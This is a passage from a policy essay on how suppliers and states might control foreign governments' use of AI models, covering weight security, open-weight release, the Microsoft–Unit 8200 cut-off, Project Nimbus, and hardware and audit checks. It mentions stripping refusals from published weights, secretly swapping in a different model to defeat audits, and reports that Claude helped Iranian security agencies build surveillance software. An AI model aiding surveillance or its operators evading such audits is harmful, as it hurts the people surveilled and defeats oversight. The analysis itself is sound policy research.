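If an American company operates the site, as Oracle does for Abu Dhabi's government cloud, the US government can order that company to stop. The host government might respond by seizing the building. If the host government's own staff run the model on machines with no outside connection, the developer can refuse updates and repairs, but the installed copy may keep working indefinitely.

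The terms of these contracts are mostly confidential, but they have to settle, among other things, whether the customer can copy the weights. The developer can keep the weights encrypted and let the chips decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *The Open-Weight Paradox* lists this among the defences against theft. It is less reassuring when the possible thief is a government that has the hardware in its own building and can spend months attacking it.

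A developer could also require a locally hosted model to have regular permission to run, for example by issuing a decryption key that expires after 30 days unless renewed. An access order would then work almost as well on that model as on one reached over a network, with a delay of up to a month. A government that paid for local hosting because it feared a cut-off would resist such a clause. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers' plans for supplier failure had not considered a legally required withdrawal. The access guarantees they recommend would protect a hospital from a foreign government's whims, but would also protect a surveillance ministry.

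The contract also determines what the developer can see. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. A government handling secret files would probably want an exemption, and if it got one, the developer would lose its main way of detecting misuse.

The United States no longer requires a licence just because the weights of a powerful closed model are going abroad. It dropped that requirement along with the AI Diffusion Rule. Unless another restriction applies, officials would have to send a letter to intervene, ideally before the weights arrive.

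### Downloaded and stolen weights

An access order can't stop a government from using weights it has already downloaded, because there is no account to close and the developer doesn't control the machine. Most of the best open models are also Chinese, so Washington has no American company to send a letter to. Even for American open models, the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, as the Harvard essay notes.

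Such an order also cannot stop someone from using stolen weights. It can reduce copying through distillation, which requires access to the running model, but a thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the developer. The only useful response is to prevent the theft through better security at the developer and at any foreign site that holds a copy.

In October, Beijing proposed rules that would let it limit the supply of new Chinese models. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce and science ministries want to add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The rules would restrict models with more than 2 trillion weights, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but the rules would exempt models that developers have already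 released.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the commerce ministry spokesperson's explanation of how the rules would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model. The table compares this treatment with the American order of June.

| Way of supplying the model | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use over a network | Licence required for any foreign national | Not an export of the model |
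| Installation in a foreign data centre | Licence required | Licence required, but automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Publication of the weights | Did not arise, since Anthropic keeps its weights | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Exempt |

The Chinese draft is more relevant to host countries because it puts the most scrutiny on handing over a private copy of a closed model. But it barely restricts the easiest route, published weights, because the ministry says companies that publish them would get a licence practically as soon as they applied. The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November, and companies must register exports of the listed technologies in the meantime.

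An automatic licence still gives Beijing a chance to refuse. The draft would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with it. A general model that was very good at hacking might fall under one of these entries, depending on the final wording. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might become stricter if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

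### Whether developers should publish weights

The case for restricting the release of model weights is that release can't be undone. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can add a filter, as Anthropic did in June, or switch the model off. Once the weights are published, it can do neither, and anyone with modest skills can remove the model's refusals. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a fictional Chinese laboratory that publishes a new model's weights a few hours after announcing it. Days later, security specialists discover that the model can find unknown software flaws as well as Mythos could, and they rush to warn the laboratories and policymakers. Nothing in the American order would prevent such a release.

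A restriction would work only if every capable developer followed it. If one laboratory publishes a good model, any government can use it, so a ban in the United States alone would mostly change whose model governments use.

Delaying the release of a model's weights would be less of a burden on developers. A laboratory could offer a new model over the network for six months, while defenders use it to find and repair flaws, and then publish the weights. The American executive order gives trusted partners early access to closed models for a similar reason. A planned delay could help a good deal against hacking, because it would add to the months that defenders already have before open models catch up. It would do little against surveillance, since a government can reread stored messages once the weights are published.

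*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the fullest argument against restricting release, or at least against restricting it without other measures. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that when rules block access to AI without offering an alternative, people turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less.

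Gomes supports this with several pieces of evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had more than two million of them by 2025, and free programs let people run small ones on home computers. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cyber security leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

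This evidence shows that people get round bans, but little of it is about governments. The smuggling case concerns chips, and an office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot is usually trying to save time. A government that wants to misuse AI against its own citizens is least monitored when it runs open weights in its own building. If laboratories stopped releasing new open weights, the government could keep using its old models or try a closed one, whose developer might notice the misuse. A limit on new open releases could therefore increase oversight of such a government.

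Gomes' argument is much stronger against orders like the one in June. Such orders make closed models less dependable, and closed models are the ones that developers can monitor. If an order pushes ministries towards open models, outsiders can learn less about what those ministries are doing, even when most of them are doing nothing wrong.

Gomes also considers restricting access while offering monitored, subsidised cloud services as an alternative. That could keep hospitals, universities and tax offices on services that auditors can monitor. Gomes concedes that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere, and a secret police force would be among them. The paper's preferred policy is to let weights circulate widely and build checks into the chips that run them.

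### How governments responded

European politicians took the shutdown as a warning about depending on foreign AI. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Fortune (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians in Finland and Germany also reacted. Much of the attention went to Mistral, a French developer reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion.

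Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order drove users towards open models. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run it across borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. The order may have influenced the timing and the advertising, but a large model takes more than two days to build, so the work must have started earlier.

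The longer trend toward Chinese models is better documented. National models in Singapore and the UAE build on Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among its top models in 2026. Cost probably explains much of this growth, and OpenRouter's traffic doesn't measure what governments use. But the June order gave governments another reason to choose these models. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says they are attractive because no country can suddenly announce a ban on using them.

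After lifting the order, the US administration still kept its allies from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access. This might help Britain or Japan, but it would do less for the Gulf states, India, Malaysia or Brazil, which are not in the G7.

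Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis after that. Europe, though a US ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. Few countries can afford to build their own frontier models, so for most the substitute is a Chinese model they can download. If China ever stopped releasing models, these countries could keep using their existing copies but would have to wait for someone else to release a better one.

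## Controls on what data centres run

In September 2025 Microsoft cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its cloud services, after journalists reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. By then the unit had apparently moved its data elsewhere. Cloud companies, chip sellers and governments can find out who a customer is, where its chips are and how busy they are. But to learn what a government uses a model for, somebody has to read the content or hear from someone who has.

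### What a cloud company knows about its customers

A cloud company knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer rents, how much data it stores and how much traffic goes in and out. Know-your-customer rules require the company to verify who the customer is and who owns it, as banks must when they open an account. Governments can also order companies to report large customers, and most companies' terms of use let them suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

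In 2024 the US Department of Commerce published the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and has separate requirements for foreign resellers. According to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a note by the law firm Gibson Dunn, a company would also have to file a report if it knew, or thought it highly probable, that a foreign customer's work could result in a large model with abilities useful for cyber attacks. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not final. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders the rule was based on.

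The reporting duty covers training, so it would not apply if a ministry rented 760 H100s to run Kimi K3. A draft bill from the House of Representatives (2026) has the same gap, because its identity checks are meant to show whether certain foreign organisations use American data centres to train models.

Josh Gottheimer, who wrote that draft, introduced another bill in June with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. These reports could in principle cover suspicious inference, but a company would have to suspect misuse and be willing to report a paying customer. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips covers inference, but only for customers from certain countries.

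Identity checks are most useful against customers who hide who they are. Mali's intelligence service got its phone surveillance system through one consultant's account with Anthropic, and a duty to ask who the work was for might have exposed this. A company learns nothing new from an identity check when a government signs the contract in its own name, since it already knows who the customer is, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry.

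### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Lawfare dates the start of the storage to 2022. The system let intelligence officers collect, play back and analyse millions of mobile phone calls a day, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026).

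Sources inside the unit told the journalists that officers had searched the recordings, alongside using AI targeting tools, to find bombing targets in Gaza. They also said that officers had used the recordings in the West Bank to blackmail people, detain them, or justify killing them afterwards (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The sources were anonymous, and Microsoft's inquiry did not test their allegations.

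Microsoft had already looked into its Israeli contracts once, and announced in May 2025 that, as far as it knew, it had kept to its human rights commitments. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a formal review and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025).

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, states that they found evidence for parts of the *Guardian* report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services. Microsoft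 has not explained what the AI services did, so the case is better evidence about a supplier's powers than about large language models.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Smith, thanked *The Guardian* for its reporting. Some of the newspaper's sources were outside Microsoft and had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Business records could show that the ministry stored a lot of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data were phone calls. The Decoder lists this among the questions the final report leaves open.

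Microsoft's own staff were not a reliable source either. Davies and Abraham report that senior people at the company worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the inquiry spread to other military units, that the head of Microsoft Israel and several governance managers left, and that Microsoft put the Israeli office under its French subsidiary.

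A foreign operator's data centre staff are often citizens of the host country. They may need its security clearances, and they may agree with what their government is doing. This weakens the assumption that they would notice misuse and object.

Israel has said little officially about the matter. The military did not answer CBS News when it asked about the data. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming operations. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but has not published any reply.

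The source's claim is plausible, because the cut-off came seven weeks after the first report. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report, according to a *Guardian* extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the recordings went. Globes reported in May 2026 that military computing units had since moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google.

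Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including language translation. Translation is an ordinary office service and also a step in understanding intercepted calls. Microsoft's terms prohibit using it on intercepted calls, but the company would have as much trouble detecting this as it had detecting the stored recordings.

Microsoft lost business by withdrawing, and the unit may have lost some time and money, but there is no sign that the withdrawal ended the surveillance. Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, further reviews when circumstances change, and closer attention to foreign security clearances. It has also given employees a way to report misuse anonymously. This may be the most useful change, since people with inside knowledge exposed this case.

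### Contracts that forbid a cut-off

Amazon and Google would find it harder to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. The Intercept (2024) found from contract documents and an internal email that "adjusted" terms drafted with the Israeli government apply to the project instead of Google's general terms of service.

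A later investigation, which The Wire republished from *+972 Magazine*, draws on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The contract forbids Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks the companies' rules, and sets heavy financial penalties if they do. According to the ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. If a foreign court secretly orders a company to hand over Israeli data, the company must alert Israel with a coded payment.

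| | Microsoft | Google and Amazon, under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Microsoft's standard terms | Terms agreed with Israel, which override the companies' own |
| Location of the data centres | Partly in the Netherlands | Israel |
| Suspension for misuse | Allowed, and used in 2025 | Forbidden, according to the leaked documents |

Google denies evading its legal obligations and says its terms and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon says it does not see what its customers run. Israel's finance ministry rejected as baseless the suggestion that it makes companies break the law, but confirmed that both companies are under "stringent contractual obligations", which it would not disclose.

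The Israel Democracy Institute, by contrast, warns that Nimbus gives Israel less control than officials claim, because the authority to switch off the servers is in California, even if the servers are near Tel Aviv. It also believes that the companies' acceptable use clauses still apply, but the leaked contract contradicts this. Its broader worry is still sound, because a contract can make a cut-off expensive but can't remove the supplier's technical ability to carry one out. A contract also doesn't bind the American government, which showed in June 2026 that it could, within hours, stop a company from serving foreign customers.

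According to the investigation, Google and Amazon won the contract partly because they accepted conditions of this kind. A government with a large budget can choose the supplier that scrutinises its plans least. This could happen as easily in the Gulf, where several American companies want the same contracts. As long as each company sets its own terms, the company with the strictest terms mainly loses customers.

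### Conditions attached to chip sales

A government that licenses chip exports can set conditions that all its suppliers must follow. It can require inspections, security standards and reports on use, prohibit particular uses, and punish a buyer that breaks its promises. The full terms that the United States set for G42 and Humain in November 2025 are not public.

More is known about an earlier agreement, which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 signed when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. It contained binding assurances on security and responsible use that the companies had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. The UAE's courts therefore could not protect G42 if it broke the agreement. But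 the arbitrators would need evidence, and Microsoft would have to be willing to bring a case against its own partner.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive continuous, anonymised reports on chip use. Inspectors would compare the reports with what they found on site and check the chips for tampering. This should work well for finding missing chips. But if every chip is present and in use, inspectors would learn only how much computing the owner does, not what it is for.

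Security standards protect chips and weights from theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale by the research organisation RAND and writes that in 2024 no AI company met even level 3, which should be enough to stop organised criminals and disloyal insiders. Better security at a Gulf data centre would make it harder for a third country to steal a closed model, but also harder for an employee to copy files that prove misuse.

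A ban on a named use, such as mass surveillance, at least makes clear what the buyer has promised not to do. It needs to distinguish mass surveillance from lawful interception, for example by requiring a court order for each person whose messages the model reads. Without that distinction, a ministry could describe almost any surveillance as ordinary police work.

The strongest sanction is to refuse the next delivery of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings of Stargate UAE will hold only about an eighth of the chips planned for the site, so G42 still has a great deal to lose by breaking a condition. A security agency that already has the few hundred chips it wants has much less to lose, though its government might restrain it for the sake of the larger project. Washington also has less leverage over Emirati government agencies now that they need no licence.

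### Checks built into the hardware

Sastry and colleagues list several technical controls that could supplement inspectors, including an international register of chips, monitoring that keeps the work private, and remote enforcement through the hardware. They wrote in 2024 that some of their ideas were in pilot projects while others still needed basic research. Most practical work since then has gone into locating chips.

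To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the delay covers a round trip, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Riyadh and Abu Dhabi are less than 800 kilometres apart, so a single such measurement from Riyadh could not show whether the chip was in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Several servers closer to the chip would locate it more precisely, but each millisecond of unexplained delay would still add 100 kilometres of uncertainty.

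Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software to locate its chips and had demonstrated it privately. The software would be optional for customers and would locate chips about as precisely as internet services locate their users. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of location check compulsory for chips under export control and would require exporters to report diverted chips. Both measures were responses to smuggling and would not affect a ministry that kept its chips at their licensed location.

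A more forceful control is to make chips stop working unless their owners regularly renew a licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could add by updating the chip's built-in software. Public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat the lock, but thinks this would be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips. The lock is still a design on paper, with no record of use in a working data centre.

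Such a lock would strengthen sanctions, because it could affect chips the buyer already has. Nvidia firmly opposes the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that chips should have no kill switches, partly because hackers or hostile states could find and use them. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company over suspected security risks in the H20. A government that runs hospitals or air defence on Nvidia's chips has good reason to fear a switch under foreign control, and may prefer Huawei's chips for that reason alone.

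Other methods are meant to identify the kind of work chips are doing. In training, thousands of chips usually work in step and exchange large amounts of data, so their power use and network traffic rise and fall together. In inference, small groups of chips work independently and are busiest when user demand is highest. Belfield describes another approach, proposed by Shavit in 2023, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns only whether the chip was in use. These methods could help enforce a limit on training, but a host country can run a downloaded model without training one.

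An auditor can also check which model produced a piece of text by running the model in question on the same request, with the same random numbers, and comparing the results word by word. The auditor has to allow for slight differences, because chips round numbers in different ways. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tested whether their version of this check could detect that an operator had secretly replaced a model with a cheaper copy that stored each weight in four bits. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.999 with no more than 300 tokens of output.

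Accuracy that high might make a new kind of condition possible. A supplier could require a ministry to run only a model with its refusals intact, and an auditor could test samples of text for signs that someone had swapped the model. The experiment tested compressed copies, so its score does not directly measure how well the method detects retrained ones. The condition would prevent some misuse, but the recorded cases suggest not much. Claude refused some requests from Iran's security agencies but still helped them build surveillance software. The auditor would also need to see the requests, which in this case are people's private messages, and would see only those that the ministry handed over.

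The table applies each check to a ministry that uses 180 H100s to read the messages of ten million people.

| Check | Result if it works perfectly | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The chips are in the capital, as declared | Who uses them |
| Expiring licence | The ministry's permission is up to date | What the chips have done since the last renewal |
| Training or inference | The chips are running a finished model | What text the model reads |
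| Proof of model | The sampled replies came from an approved model | What the ministry did with the replies |

### Why harmful inference is hard to recognise

In the earlier calculation, the ministry's model reads 100 billion tokens a day and writes 1 billion. A health service summarising long patient records could easily produce the same volumes using the same model and chips. Electricity meters, network monitors and usage reports would give the same results for both. An unusual pattern might justify a question, but a ministry could give an innocent answer that nobody outside could disprove.

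Nuclear inspectors can use a sample of dust to distinguish uranium enriched for a bomb from uranium enriched for most power stations. AI inspectors have no equivalent test, because a model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it is summarising a patient's record or a dissident's emails.

Inspectors could tell the difference by reading the content, but few governments would allow it. A defence ministry's requests contain military secrets, which a foreign inspector might pass to an intelligence agency. A tax office's requests contain the finances of everyone in the country. If the ministry is reading people's messages, an inspector who checks its requests would read those messages too. Microsoft refused to look at the Israeli files because it promises all its customers privacy. That promise protects hospitals and companies, but it also protected an agency that was storing other people's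 private calls.

A program inside a sealed part of the processor could do part of the inspectors' reading by examining each request and reporting only whether it looked like a prohibited use. As in the search for dissidents, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms, and inspectors would have to open a patient's record to investigate each one at a health service. Someone would also have to decide what the program looked for, and a government that distrusted the supplier would also distrust any program it provided.

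The text alone often does not show whether a model is being misused. A model that searches a suspect's emails for evidence of a bomb plot does the same work whether or not a judge has approved the search. In Mali, the consultant removed the step that checked for a warrant, and an auditor could have found this change in the software without reading any phone records. Comparing the names a system has searched with the warrants courts have issued would be a good test of misuse in many countries. A domestic court or privacy regulator could make this comparison without showing anything to foreigners, but the governments that cause the most concern are the least likely to have a court or regulator that is independent enough.

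Ord notes that operators can also spread inference over many sites. Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting controls to industrial quantities of computing power, to protect the privacy of small users. That is sensible for training, but 180 H100s fit in only about 23 ordinary eight-chip servers. A threshold low enough to catch every group of eight chips would cover up to 2.5 million servers worldwide, if the whole stock of March 2026 consisted of H100s. Most would belong to companies, universities and hospitals that had given no reason for an inspection.

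These limits matter less for very large operations. A government would need tens of thousands of H100s to have a model reason at length about everyone's messages, and running them would be much harder without a known data centre, a large power supply and regular deliveries of parts. A supplier could ask what the chips were for and stop deliveries if the answers were not credible. Monitoring could therefore make misuse on the largest scale riskier for a government, while leaving it free to hunt a few thousand opponents.

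### Agreements between states

Belfield has the most detailed plan for making such controls international. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would promote access to AI and check that countries enforced safety rules. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries that passed those checks to import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a serial number for every chip and a common register, then add random audits and, later, features built into the chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

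The plan relies on a bottleneck in chip production. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each controlled good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Belfield designed the plan to govern the training of frontier models, which only five to ten companies can afford, and notes that it would be much less attractive if training no longer required huge amounts of computing power. Host countries run finished models, and there are far more of them. The chip register would still help show how many chips each government had, and the threat of losing imports would give governments some reason to follow the rules.

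Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, including the development and use of dangerous models. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course. The paper lists about 400 research questions, including which computing power governments would have to monitor during a halt and how they could do so. A halt would be simpler to verify than a ban on surveillance, because heavy computing at a site that should be doing no AI work would point to a violation. But a halt would also stop hospitals from using AI. Barnett and Scher give this scenario a medium risk of locking in bad political arrangements, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, though they rate their other scenarios as no better.

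The agreements that governments have signed leave out the hardest cases. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. It requires its members to make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But it lets a country exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as they comply with international law, and it excludes national defence altogether. Intelligence agencies and armed forces carry out most of this kind of misuse.

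Host countries are likely to object that the states supplying chips and models would be judging others by rules they do not accept for themselves, and that exemption supports the objection. The American government blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance. If Washington told Riyadh that American chips came with a ban on domestic surveillance, Saudi officials could reasonably ask why the same ban did not apply in the United States.

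The objection affects whether the rules would work, because inspections depend on cooperation. A government that thinks the rules are a cover for American interests will cooperate as little as it can, or buy Chinese chips. Surveillance is no less harmful because of the objection, and a seller is still entitled to refuse a sale. Equal treatment would mean that American and European agencies accepted the same conditions, such as a court order for each search and outside audits of the records. These agencies would probably resist foreign inspectors for the same reasons as everyone else.

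A narrower agreement among suppliers might be easier to reach. They could settle on a few prohibited uses and a standard of evidence, refuse to sign contracts that rule out suspension, and agree not to take over work that another supplier had stopped for misuse. Such an agreement would not affect a ministry that ran open-weight models on its own machines, but it could have made a difference in the Israeli case, where the customer had two other suppliers ready. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all American, so the United States could have imposed the same rule on all three without a treaty.
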